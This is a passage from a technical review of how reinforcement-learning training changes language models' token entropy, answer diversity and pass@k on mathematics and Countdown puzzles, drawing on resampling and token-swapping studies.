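They then changed only how they selected tokens, taking the top fifth of each response instead of the top fifth of the whole batch. Scores rose by 8 to 13 points, to 82.5, 32.2 and 26.3 per cent. They think this happened because a cut across the batch keeps most tokens of long, uncertain responses, which are usually wrong, and can discard nearly all of a short, confident, correct one. Measurements in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) fit this explanation. Tokens from wrong responses were over-represented among high-entropy tokens, while the low-entropy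 distributions for right and wrong responses were almost the same.

All of these runs with the top-fifth rule used a single seed. Across three seeds, full DAPO training in the same study had a standard deviation of 10.7 points on MATH500 and 5.0 on AIME 2024, so a six-point advantage in one pair of runs could easily be chance. The tests support the claim that a model can learn from the high-entropy minority of tokens, but they don't show whether it learns better that way.

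### Long tails and connecting words

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object to using entropy to find close decisions, because a position with one clear favourite and a long, flat tail of unlikely tokens can also have high entropy. Suppose the favourite has a probability of 90 per cent and a thousand other tokens have 0.01 per cent each. The entropy is 1.02 nats, well above the threshold of 0.672. An even choice between two tokens has only 0.69 nats, so it would rank lower.

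They instead measure the margin, which is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. The margin is about 0.9 in the first case and zero in the second. On artificial distributions with margins between 0.3 and 0.4, entropy mostly ranged from 1.5 to 4.8 nats. The tail's effect depends on the sampler. With unrestricted sampling, the model would draw a tail token one time in ten, while top-p truncation at 0.9 would remove the tail and leave only the most likely token.

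Liu and colleagues' training method gives tokens with small margins more of the credit for a successful response and less of the penalty for a failed one. With a 2-billion-parameter model, it beat plain GRPO by an average of 6.55 points across five sets of training problems, and the model's answers became two to three times longer. They did not test an entropy-based version and do not claim that the margin is a more reliable way to identify important choices than entropy.

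Feng and colleagues object more generally that very different distributions can have the same entropy. They select the 10 per cent of tokens whose next-token distribution differs most from the average at the same position across a group of responses. About half of the selected tokens had low entropy, and training on the selected tokens gave higher averages than training on all tokens at every model size (50.7 compared with 46.3 per cent at 7B). Useful updates can therefore include positions that an entropy ranking would exclude. But responses diverge after their first few words, so tokens at the same position usually have little to do with each other. A confident prediction may differ from the average only because the other responses are in the middle of different sentences.

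The prominence of words like "wait" and "thus" raises a further question, because a model may be unsure how to phrase a transition while having already settled what comes next. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split the vocabulary into a list of connectives and formatting tokens, which they call scaffolding, and everything else, which they call content. Token entropy then divides exactly into three parts:

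h = h(scaffolding or content) + s · h(which scaffolding token) + (1 − s) · h(which content token)

Here s is the total probability of scaffolding tokens. In models with up to 3 billion parameters that had been trained heavily on mathematics or trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, scaffolding accounted for 26 to 41 per cent of the top fifth. Across the Qwen2.5 models and their relatives tested on the same reference solutions, ranking positions by content entropy alone would have replaced 40 to 48 per cent of the top fifth.

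However, the choice of connecting word can affect what follows, and replacing "thus" with "however" may well change the content that comes next. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it, compared with 0.69 nats for a fair coin toss.

### Choices that drop out of the top fifth

Even if every important choice began at a token in the top fifth by entropy, the average over all tokens could rise while the model lost those choices. The 32B model that trained on all tokens wrote an average of 9,644 tokens per response on AIME 2024. Suppose a 10,000-token response has ten points where the model is equally likely to choose either of two methods, and training makes it always choose the same one at each point. Total token entropy falls by 6.9 nats, but the average falls by only 0.0007. If the roughly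 2,000 other high-entropy positions each gain 0.01 nats because the wording has become slightly freer, they add 20 nats, and the average rises overall. The average over the top fifth alone would also rise, since most high-entropy positions are not choices of method.

Ranking the positions again at each checkpoint makes the loss of entropy even harder to see. A choice that training has pushed from 50–50 to 99–1 has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, so it drops out of the top fifth and another position replaces it. The average over the top fifth can stay high even after many choices have collapsed.

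Wang and colleagues avoided this by sorting positions by their entropy under the base model and tracking how each band changed. But each band covers 5 per cent of all positions, so its average entropy can rise even if entropy collapses at some of them. Their text also came from the trained model. If that model always used method A, the text would still contain the point where the base model gave both A and B substantial probability, but none of the choices that arise within B.

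The same re-ranking affects training on the top fifth. With only two options, a choice falls below 0.672 nats once one of them exceeds about 60 per cent. The 75 to 25 split between methods that the Gibbs target retained in the earlier example has 0.562 nats, so it is below this threshold. The limit is less exact in practice, because the threshold changes with each batch and real positions usually offer several wordings in addition to the choice of method. At 99 to 1, though, the choice will almost certainly be outside the selected fifth. The update then stops directly reinforcing the dominant option, but it also doesn't reinforce the other option when a rare response takes it and succeeds, which could have brought the lost method back.

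## Resampling and swapping tokens to find which ones change the outcome

The effect of choosing one token over another depends on what the model writes next, so high token entropy does not show that the choice matters. In an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), a model comparing figures in company reports gives substantial probability to both "company" and "company's", which mean nearly the same. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classified tokens by function and found that most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. A more direct test is to replace a token, let the model finish the response, and see whether the final answer changes.

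### How entropy limits a token's influence

Suppose the prefix is fixed and the model draws the next token and then completes the response. The mutual information between that token and the final answer is

I(token; answer) = H(token) − H(token | answer)

where the last term is the uncertainty about the token that remains once the answer is known. That term is never negative, so the mutual information cannot exceed the token entropy.

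If two tokens are equally likely and one always leads to the right answer and the other to a wrong one, the mutual information is 0.69 nats, the full token entropy. If the two tokens are synonyms and the same answers follow both, the mutual information is zero, although the token entropy is still 0.69 nats. If one token has a probability of 99.9 per cent, the mutual information is at most 0.008 nats, whichever answers follow the other token. Low entropy therefore limits a token's influence, but high entropy doesn't guarantee that it has any.

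A similar limit applies to each token separately. Drawing a token of probability p changes the probability of any answer by at most 1 − p, because the probability before the draw is an average over all possible tokens, in which that token already has weight p. A token with a probability of 95 per cent can therefore raise or lower the chance of success by at most five percentage points.

These limits apply to single positions. If a response has 100 positions and each carries a 1 per cent risk of a fatal error, 63 per cent of responses will contain at least one, even though the entropy at each position is only 0.056 nats. Mutual information is also an average over all draws, so it can be low even when a rare token decides the outcome of the few responses that contain it.

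The mutual information summed over every position in a response, and averaged over the policy's own responses, exactly equals the answer entropy, by the same chain rule that turns token entropies into sequence entropy. An even choice among four answers has 1.39 nats of entropy, whereas the 1,000-token response considered earlier had 118 nats of token entropy, so only about 1 per cent of the token entropy can concern the answer in such a case. Most of the rest must come from choices of wording, layout or route that leave the answer open or unchanged.

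### Resampling from every position

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to find the tokens that affect the answer. They called a token a "forking token" if replacing it with another probable token would significantly change the outcome. Six months later, Wang and colleagues used the same name for tokens with high entropy, so "outcome-changing token" is a less ambiguous term for the original meaning.

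The method starts with one response, which the model writes by choosing its most likely token at each step. At every position, the program considers up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent. It appends each one to the original prefix and samples 30 completions. A second language model extracts the final answers. The program weights these answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them, which gives an outcome distribution for that position. The sequence of distributions shows how the likely answer shifts as the response grows.

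To detect abrupt shifts, Bigelow and colleagues reduced each distribution to one number, its distance from the starting distribution. They then used a statistical model that divided the resulting curve into straight segments and allowed jumps between them. They counted a response as having a change point if the data favoured at least one jump over none by a factor of more than nine. This distance measure would miss a switch between two answers that are equally far from the starting distribution.

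A second analysis measures the survival rate, which is the chance that the model reaches the end of a response without drawing an alternative token that would substantially change the outcome. At each position, it adds up the probabilities of the alternatives whose outcome distributions lie more than 0.6 from that of the original token. With two possible answers, this threshold corresponds to a shift of about 42 percentage points.

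All the responses came from GPT-3.5, with about 30 questions per task:

| Task | What the model has to do | Responses with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Answer multiple-choice mathematics problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Solve school-level word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
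| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The two measures were uncorrelated, and CoinFlip shows how they can disagree. If a response has a 5 per cent risk of a divergent token at each of 30 positions, its survival rate is 0.21. But sampling the expected token at any one of those positions barely changes the outcome distribution, so no change point appears. Change points show where the answer became settled in this response, while the survival rate also accounts for divergent tokens that could have been sampled but weren't.

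In one HotpotQA response, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the model had to name an actress born on a given date. It wrote "Mia", and almost all the probability shifted to Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. A less obvious case came from a word problem about electricity use, where the correct answer, $21, was the most likely at the start. After the words "weekly consumption", an opening parenthesis led mostly to the answer $3,528, whereas "by" led mostly to $504. The parenthesis only introduced a remark that the solution did not need. These cases are compatible with a theorem by Papamichalis and Ruane, under which even a choice between connecting words can carry a full bit of information about the answer if later content depends on it.

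Many change points in LastLetter, AQuA and MMLU are less interesting because they occurred near the end of the response, where the language model was writing down its answer. Others may be false positives. Bigelow and colleagues found that these were common when the outcome distribution barely moved, so they tuned the change-point model by hand to reduce them. They also found almost no correlation between change points and the probability of the token at that position, and many of the clearest change points fell on likely tokens. A near-certain token cannot shift the distribution much by itself, so a jump there must be noise or the combined effect of several neighbouring tokens.

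### Newer models and the problem of noise

With 30 completions, an answer whose true share is 50 per cent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A curve made from such estimates will look jagged even if no token matters. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, therefore repeated the analysis with far more samples, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and 200 completions per alternative, or 1.77 billion tokens in all. (An AI agent, Silico, carried out the research and drafted the paper under human direction.)

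For two questions, increasing the sample to as many as 1,000 completions per alternative smoothed the curves almost everywhere but left a few sharp jumps. The disagreement between independent sets of samples shrank nearly in proportion to one over the square root of their size, as expected if the noise comes only from sampling. Much of the apparent sensitivity to individual tokens in small samples is therefore sampling noise, while the sharp jumps are real features of the model.

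Separating noise from real jumps also makes it possible to use fewer completions. The program splits the response wherever it detects a jump, then combines the answer counts from neighbouring positions within each segment, giving nearer ones more weight. With 30 completions per alternative at every token, the smoothed estimates for Llama were as accurate as raw estimates from about seven times as many. Testing only every 16th token requires even fewer completions, but largely misses the jumps. Smoothing also works less well around large jumps, where precision matters most. It improved estimates around jumps of more than 10 percentage points, made no reliable difference above 15, and slightly worsened estimates above 20.

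Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for tokens that reduce the chance of a correct answer. They had seven Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models each answer 230 mathematics problems once, and sampled 64 completions at every position they tested. A token qualified if the success rate fell by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for noise. They then sampled new completions from just before and just after the first such token in each wrong response. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of word problems, 60 per cent of the completions from before the token were correct, compared with 23 per cent of those from after it.

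Tokens other than the model's first choice, at positions with at least 0.056 nats of entropy, made up 3 to 5 per cent of all tokens but 18 to 62 per cent of the detected drops. Positions below 0.056 nats made up 64 to 78 per cent of all tokens and 9 to 48 per cent of the drops. But most or all of these low-entropy drops must be spurious. At such a position the first choice has a probability above 99 per cent, so writing it can lower the chance of success by at most one percentage point, and the test requires a drop of at least 18. Where the true success rate stays at 50 per cent, about one position in 360 would pass the test by chance, and a long response has many positions. A mismatch between the original sampling and the restarted completions could also produce false drops. High-entropy positions therefore probably account for a larger share of the real drops than of the detected ones.

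*Reasoning Pattern Matters* combines entropy with resampling in a test that needs less computation. It takes the five positions with the highest entropy in a response, tries three alternative tokens at each, and samples ten completions per alternative. A position qualifies if, for at least one alternative, more than half the completions end in a different answer from the original response. This removes many choices between synonyms, but it cannot find an outcome-changing token outside the top five. The test also does not resample after the original token, so on a question where the model's answer usually changes from one sample to the next, even an irrelevant substitution would pass.

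### Swapping tokens between the base and trained models

Resampling one model shows which of its choices affect the outcome. *Sparse but Critical* swaps tokens between a base model and its trained version to find out which changes from training affect it. The main experiments use Qwen2.5-32B and the two trained versions compared earlier, one from DAPO and one from SimpleRL, the more constrained GRPO run.

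The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the models' next-token distributions differ at each position. It is symmetric, zero for identical distributions, and at most log 2. The many positions that hardly changed mostly had low entropy, but some had high entropy, as expected under the Gibbs target when the choice of token does not affect success. With SimpleRL, but not with DAPO, the large changes occurred mainly where the base model had been uncertain.

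Even large changes seldom introduced a new token. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and over 90 per cent for SimpleRL. The average divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end.

In the forward experiment, the base model writes the response, but the trained model supplies the token wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold. In the reverse experiment, the trained model writes and the base model supplies those tokens. After a set number of interventions, the model writing the response finishes it alone. The table gives the approximate number of tokens needed to reach the other model's accuracy, excluding interventions that did not change the token.

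| Benchmark and training | Direction | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | above 14% |
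| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Forward | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Reverse | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | below 4.5% |

The forward results show that the base model can write the rest of a successful response if it gets help at a small share of positions. Supplying an opening step in Countdown tests a similar ability. In *Sparse but Critical*, help at random positions barely improved accuracy, so the choice of positions matters. The reverse results show that the trained model's accuracy depends on its choices at such positions, and that it often cannot recover when the base model makes those choices instead.

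The forward result is not guaranteed, even though the experiment replaces the base model's tokens exactly where the models differ. A proof in the paper's appendix shows that if the program swaps every token whose KL divergence exceeds ε, the divergence between the mixed policy and the trained one over whole responses is at most ε times the average number of unswapped tokens. With ε = 0.03 and 1,000 such tokens, this allows up to 30 nats, enough for very different distributions. Accuracy still recovered in the experiment, which indicates that the many small remaining differences together matter little for accuracy.

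Neither direction shows that any single token is decisive. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of interventions grew. If the 29 reverse changes for SimpleRL on AIME 2024 had equal proportional effects, each would cut accuracy by about 4 per cent of its current value. For the 173 changes under DAPO, each would cut it by about 1 per cent. Many of the substituted tokens also looked interchangeable with the originals to a human reader. Separating a few outcome-changing tokens from many small influences would require resampling after each substitution.

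### Accuracy gained and methods lost

The cross-sampling experiments measured accuracy, which can improve with or without a loss of diversity. In the earlier example, the reference policy chose methods A and B equally often and succeeded 90 per cent of the time with A and 30 per cent with B, for an overall accuracy of 60 per cent. Suppose training only makes the model always choose A. Taking the method token from the trained model then recovers the whole gain, raising the reference policy's accuracy to 90 per cent, but removes B. Suppose instead that training only makes the later step always right. Taking that step's token from the trained model also recovers the whole gain, raising accuracy to 100 per cent, and keeps both methods.

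The sampling settings would also hide some of the diversity that remains. *Sparse but Critical* used top-p truncation at 0.7 for the AIME experiments. Under the Gibbs target at small β, A has a probability of 75 per cent in this example, so truncation would remove B altogether. A model at its target and one that had lost B would then produce the same choice of method. The truncated divergence between them at that position would be zero. (The finding that most positions barely changed did hold up when the researchers used estimates of the full distributions.)

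Tracking final answers can also miss a choice of method. If methods A and B both always succeed, the token that selects between them has no mutual information with the answer, even though it determines the whole solution. But resampling can track other outcomes. In StoryCloze the outcome was the story's ending, and in mathematics it could be the solution method. If the text always reveals which method the model used, the mutual information between tokens and method, summed over the response, would then equal the entropy of the method choice.

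With a pass-or-fail reward, resampling from the reference policy could also be used to estimate the Gibbs target's next-token probabilities at a particular position. The only unknown in those probabilities is the chance of success after each token, which resampling estimates. Comparing the target's probabilities with the trained model's after the same prefix would show whether training had overshot the target there, regardless of whether mean token entropy had risen or fallen.

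## Models whose token entropy rose while their answers narrowed

Resampling from every position takes a lot of compute, but a few dozen complete responses per question are enough to estimate answer entropy. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured answer entropy and mean token entropy in five models trained by reinforcement learning and in their starting models. In two of the five, mean token entropy rose while answer entropy fell, by 49 per cent in one and 62 per cent in the other.

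### Two entropies from the same samples

The researchers sampled 32 responses to every question in five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC23 (another US mathematics contest), MATH500, Minerva (university-level science and mathematics problems) and OlympiadBench. They averaged token entropy within each response, then over responses, then over questions. For answer entropy, they extracted the final answers to each question and computed the entropy of their observed frequencies. They included wrong answers and treated all responses without a final answer as sharing one additional answer. The result is zero if all 32 answers agree and log 32, or 3.47 nats, if all differ.

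ProRL-1.5B, AceReason and Skywork started from models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DAPO-32B started from Qwen2.5-32B, which had only been pretrained. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning. Each estimated total is token entropy multiplied by length.

| Trained model | Accuracy (%) | Mean token entropy | Length (tokens) | Estimated total (nats) | Answer entropy |
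|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 10,422 → 6,479 | 4,600 → 3,400 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 7,745 → 6,995 | 2,900 → 1,600 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 7,745 → 10,096 | 2,900 → 1,600 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 6,755 → 8,697 | 2,200 → 1,200 | 0.54 → 0.38 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1,426 → 4,989 | 260 → 1,450 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

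Accuracy rose and answer entropy fell for every model on every benchmark, but mean token entropy rose in some cases and fell in others. Wu and colleagues conclude that more uncertainty at individual steps does not establish that a model's answers are more diverse. They also compare the two 7-billion-parameter models, which share a starting point. On all five benchmarks, Skywork has lower token entropy but higher answer entropy than the other model.

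A raised upper clipping limit probably explains much of the rise in token entropy. Token entropy also increased steadily under DAPO's raised limit in *Sparse but Critical*. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the ProRL model, gives an upper limit of 40 per cent, compared with DAPO's 28. NVIDIA also added a small KL penalty to keep entropy up and sampled at temperature 1.2 during training.

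The two entropies describe slightly different policies. Wu and colleagues sampled responses at temperature 0.6 with top-p truncation at 0.95, so answer entropy describes the output of that narrower sampler. They computed token entropy by running each model over its finished responses, and they describe no truncation at this step. If training lengthened the tails of unlikely tokens that truncation removes, measured token entropy would rise even though the sampled text became no more varied.

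### Opposite movements in the estimated total

Token entropy rose and answer entropy fell in both ProRL and DAPO-32B, but estimated sequence entropy fell in ProRL and rose in DAPO-32B. ProRL's responses became 38 per cent shorter, which more than offset an 18 per cent rise in token entropy. DAPO-32B's responses became three and a half times as long and their token entropy also rose, so estimated sequence entropy grew more than fivefold.

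Multiplying the averages gives only an estimate, which is too low if longer responses also have higher entropy per token. The mismatch between the sampler and the full model adds an error of unknown size.

Multiplying within each benchmark and then averaging gives slightly different figures. The estimate falls from 4,600 to 3,300 nats for ProRL and rises from 310 to 1,510 nats for DAPO-32B. The DAPO-32B estimate rises on all five benchmarks. The ProRL estimate falls on four but rises on MATH500, from 2,400 to 2,700 nats, because ProRL's responses there were only 11 per cent shorter. The fall for ProRL is therefore less certain than the rise for DAPO-32B.

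The training settings also partly explain ProRL's shorter responses. NVIDIA limited the context to about 8,000 tokens for most of the training, less than the starting model's average response in these tests, and extended it to 16,000 only in the last stage. In the middle of training, the company also penalized responses that did not end properly. A fall in sequence entropy caused by a length limit is weak evidence of how many ways of solving a problem the model has lost.

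Length also explains most of the puzzle about Skywork and AceReason. Skywork's entropy per token is 30 per cent lower than AceReason's, but its responses are 44 per cent longer, so both models have a total entropy of about 1,600 nats per response. Their answer entropies differ by only 0.04 nats on average and 0.01 nats on AIME 2024.

After training, ProRL's answer entropy makes up only 0.66 of its roughly 3,400 nats of sequence entropy. Even an exact measurement of sequence entropy would therefore barely reflect the narrowing of its answers.

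### How much of the narrowing is accuracy

If a question has one right answer, a more accurate model usually has lower answer entropy. Let p be the chance of answering correctly and W the entropy among the wrong answers alone. Then

answer entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) · W

If a model is right a quarter of the time and spreads the remaining probability evenly over ten wrong answers, its answer entropy is 2.29 nats. If it becomes right three quarters of the time and the ten wrong answers stay equally likely, its answer entropy falls to 1.14 nats. The Gibbs target makes this kind of change because it multiplies the probability of every wrong response by the same factor. A policy that had reached its target could therefore show the fall in answer entropy that Wu and colleagues measured. They accept that concentrating on a unique right answer is useful.

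An earlier version of the paper stated as a theorem that the target always has lower entropy than the reference. The proof equated the drop in entropy with the KL divergence from the reference, but the two are not equal in general. The October 2026 revision replaces the theorem with two examples, one in which entropy rises and one in which it falls.

The published averages allow a rough test of how much of the fall in answer entropy higher accuracy can explain. If one wrong answer among 32 responses to a question becomes right, the estimated answer entropy falls most when the other 31 were already right, from 0.139 nats to zero. One response in 32 is 3.1 percentage points of accuracy, so turning wrong answers into right ones can lower answer entropy by at most 0.045 nats per point.

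ProRL's accuracy rose by 10.9 points on average, which could explain at most 0.48 nats of the 0.64-nat fall in its answer entropy. DAPO-32B's gain of 18.3 points could explain at most 0.81 nats of a 1.00-nat fall. On Minerva, all five models' answer entropy fell by more than their accuracy gains could explain. ProRL gained 7.1 points there, which could explain at most 0.32 nats of a 0.75-nat fall. AceReason-14B gained 0.8 points, which could explain at most 0.03 nats of a 0.16-nat fall. On the other four benchmarks, accuracy gains might explain the whole fall for AceReason and Skywork.

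The excess has several possible causes. A model may settle on the same wrong answer more often, or lose right answers on some questions while gaining them on others. It may also write equivalent answers more uniformly, which would matter if the program that extracts answers treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different. It could also leave fewer responses unfinished. ProRL's starting model averaged 16,363 tokens on AIME 2024, about half the 32,768-token limit, so some of its responses probably never reached an answer.

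Questions that a model cannot solve offer a cleaner test, because its accuracy on them does not rise. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the distinct answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B gave during training, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. They drew the same number of samples from each untrained model for comparison. On questions for which every answer so far had been wrong, the models gave fewer distinct answers during training than the untrained models did.

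Since GRPO gets no training signal from groups in which every response is wrong, Song and colleagues infer that the narrowing spread from solved questions to unsolved ones. Their comparison is not perfectly matched, because the trained and untrained models leave somewhat different questions unsolved.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result in models that had finished training. Across 256 responses per question, answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, even on questions that the base model never or almost never solved. On harder questions, training often led the model to concentrate on wrong answers.

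The Gibbs target would not produce this narrowing among wrong answers. If the reference policy never solves a question, all its responses earn the same reward, so the target equals the reference policy and has the same answer entropy. If the reference policy solves the question very rarely, a small β moves probability to the right answer without favoring some wrong answers over others. The fall in answer entropy therefore has at least two components, which are the improvement that the objective rewards and a further, unrewarded narrowing among wrong answers.

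### Correct answers gained and lost

Wu and colleagues also asked whether training leaves a model unable to produce some correct answers that it could produce before. They sampled the starting model and the trained model many times on each question, and counted a question as solved if at least one response was correct. A question is retained if both models solve it, gained if only the trained model does, and lost if only the starting model does. The questions cover mathematics, science, programming, factual recall and other tasks. For the three smaller models in the table, the researchers drew 8,192 samples per mathematics question and 2,048 for each of the others. For the two larger models, they drew half as many.

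| Trained model | Retained | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

The trained models could still solve most of the questions their starting models solved, 94 per cent for ProRL and more for the others. Some gains and losses happen by chance, since a model that solves a question once in 8,192 tries on average will fail to solve it in 37 per cent of sets of 8,192 samples. But two identical models would show about as many gains as losses, so chance doesn't explain ProRL's 163 losses and 36 gains. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus's 23 losses and 16 gains could easily be due to chance.

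On AIME 2024, ProRL's pass@8192 was 83.3 per cent, compared with 93.3 for its starting model. It lost three of the 30 problems and gained none. If gains and losses were equally likely, all three changes would be losses one time in eight. AceReason-7B and Skywork-7B neither gained nor lost any problems. ProRL's results on Minerva (22 lost, none gained) and OlympiadBench (26 lost, three gained) are much stronger evidence.

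A second weakness of AIME at such large sample sizes is that lucky guesses can count as solutions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 8,192 tries. A language model does not guess uniformly, but one with widely scattered wrong answers will sometimes be right by luck. When training narrows the model's answers, the model loses these lucky hits as well as real solutions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking only final answers may credit faulty reasoning, and that with enough samples even rare false passes affect the counts.

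The trained model may also still be able to answer a lost question. After 8,192 failed attempts, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 1 in 2,700. Top-p truncation may have prevented some correct responses from being sampled.

On some puzzle tasks, a trained model does better than its starting model with one sample but worse with many. On problems about family relationships, ProRL solved 84 per cent with one sample, while its starting model solved 14 per cent. With 1,024 samples, ProRL solved 88 per cent and the starting model solved all of them. ProRL's answers to most questions were thus settled at the first attempt, and further attempts seldom changed them. On a graph-colouring task, however, ProRL kept its lead with more samples. It solved 88 per cent of the problems with one sample and all of them with eight, while the starting model almost never succeeded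 with one sample and reached 90 per cent only with 4,096.

### Fine-tuning compared with DAPO

Wu and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained by supervised fine-tuning and one by DAPO, to see whether other training methods lose answers in the same way. With 256 samples per question on AIME 2025, AMC23, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, the fine-tuned model solved 97 questions that the starting model had missed and missed 46 that it had solved, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110. On AIME 2024, both ended within one problem of the starting model.

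DAPO nevertheless did better with a single sample on several benchmarks. On Minerva it solved 40.8 per cent of problems, compared with 36.0 per cent for the fine-tuned model, but with 256 samples it solved only 55.2 per cent, compared with the fine-tuned model's 66.9. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning can also introduce solutions from whoever wrote the examples. Wu and colleagues note that identifying which part of a training recipe causes gains or losses would require changing one part at a time.

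They also followed a single DAPO run on ProRL's starting model. At step 30, the model had gained 13 OlympiadBench questions and lost 22. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0 per cent before training to 79.7 per cent. Because the starting point, questions and sampling budget stayed the same, the growing imbalance is clearer evidence of a cumulative loss than a comparison between unrelated models would be.

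### What the losses imply about the target

With a pass-or-fail reward and a fixed reference, every correct response is at least as likely under the Gibbs target as under the reference. Wu and colleagues prove in their revision that the target's pass@k therefore cannot be lower than the reference's for any k, if samples are drawn directly from the two distributions. ProRL lost 56 questions and gained 5 on the mathematics benchmarks, where its training reward was pass or fail. This suggests that it did not reach the target defined by its original starting model, although truncated sampling weakens the inference. NVIDIA used graded rewards for programming and puzzles, so the target itself may favour one correct solution over another in those domains.

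NVIDIA also replaced ProRL's reference several times with a recent copy of the policy, because the KL penalty had come to dominate the loss and was holding back further improvement. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if training converges in every round before the reference is replaced, i rounds have the same optimum as one round with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. This would change little for ProRL's pass-or-fail tasks, because its β of 0.0001 is already so small that the target excludes practically all wrong responses to any question the reference can realistically solve.

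That result depends on each round reaching its optimum, but NVIDIA reset the reference when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving. Suppose that before a reset, the policy has nearly stopped producing a correct solution that the original model found occasionally. The new reference then gives that solution the same low probability, and the penalty no longer pulls the policy back towards the original probability. Because the solution's probability under the new target is proportional to its probability under the new reference, a policy could match the target exactly and still be unable to solve questions that the original model could.

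## Countdown, where every correct solution can be listed

In Countdown, a number puzzle, the player must reach a target from three or four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. From 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, one can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Each calculation counts as a different answer, whereas most mathematics questions have one right answer, so counting answers to them cannot show whether a model has stopped using some of the ways to reach it. A program can list every calculation that works, and Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used such lists to locate the point in a response where training narrows the range of solutions.

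### Counting solutions and openings

The solver lists all valid expressions for a puzzle and merges those that differ only in the order or grouping of additions or multiplications, so 4 × 7 and 7 × 4 count as one solution. A second, independently written program produced the same lists for 500 puzzles. Solution coverage is the share of listed solutions that appear at least once in a fixed number of samples, averaged over puzzles.

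Zhou and Li also group solutions by their first number and operator, which they call the entrance and which amounts to an opening move. Both solutions above open with 4 ×, while 7 × (9 − 5) − 4 opens with 7 ×. Their 150 test puzzles have 379 openings that can lead to a solution, or about 2.5 each. The chance of solving a puzzle through opening b is a product of two factors:

P(solve through b) = P(start with b) × P(finish correctly, having started with b)

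A route can disappear because the model no longer starts it or can no longer finish it. The label comes from the final answer, and the model may try several openings in its reasoning before it answers with one.

### Coverage in two training runs

In the first run, Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, which uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. They sampled one response per puzzle at a time and used no KL penalty, so the run had no single Gibbs target. For the second run, they used public checkpoints from GRPO training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They tested these checkpoints on 135 of the puzzles, leaving out 15 that the model might have trained on. All figures come from 320 samples per puzzle.

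| Run and step | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, untrained | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.005 | 0.218 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
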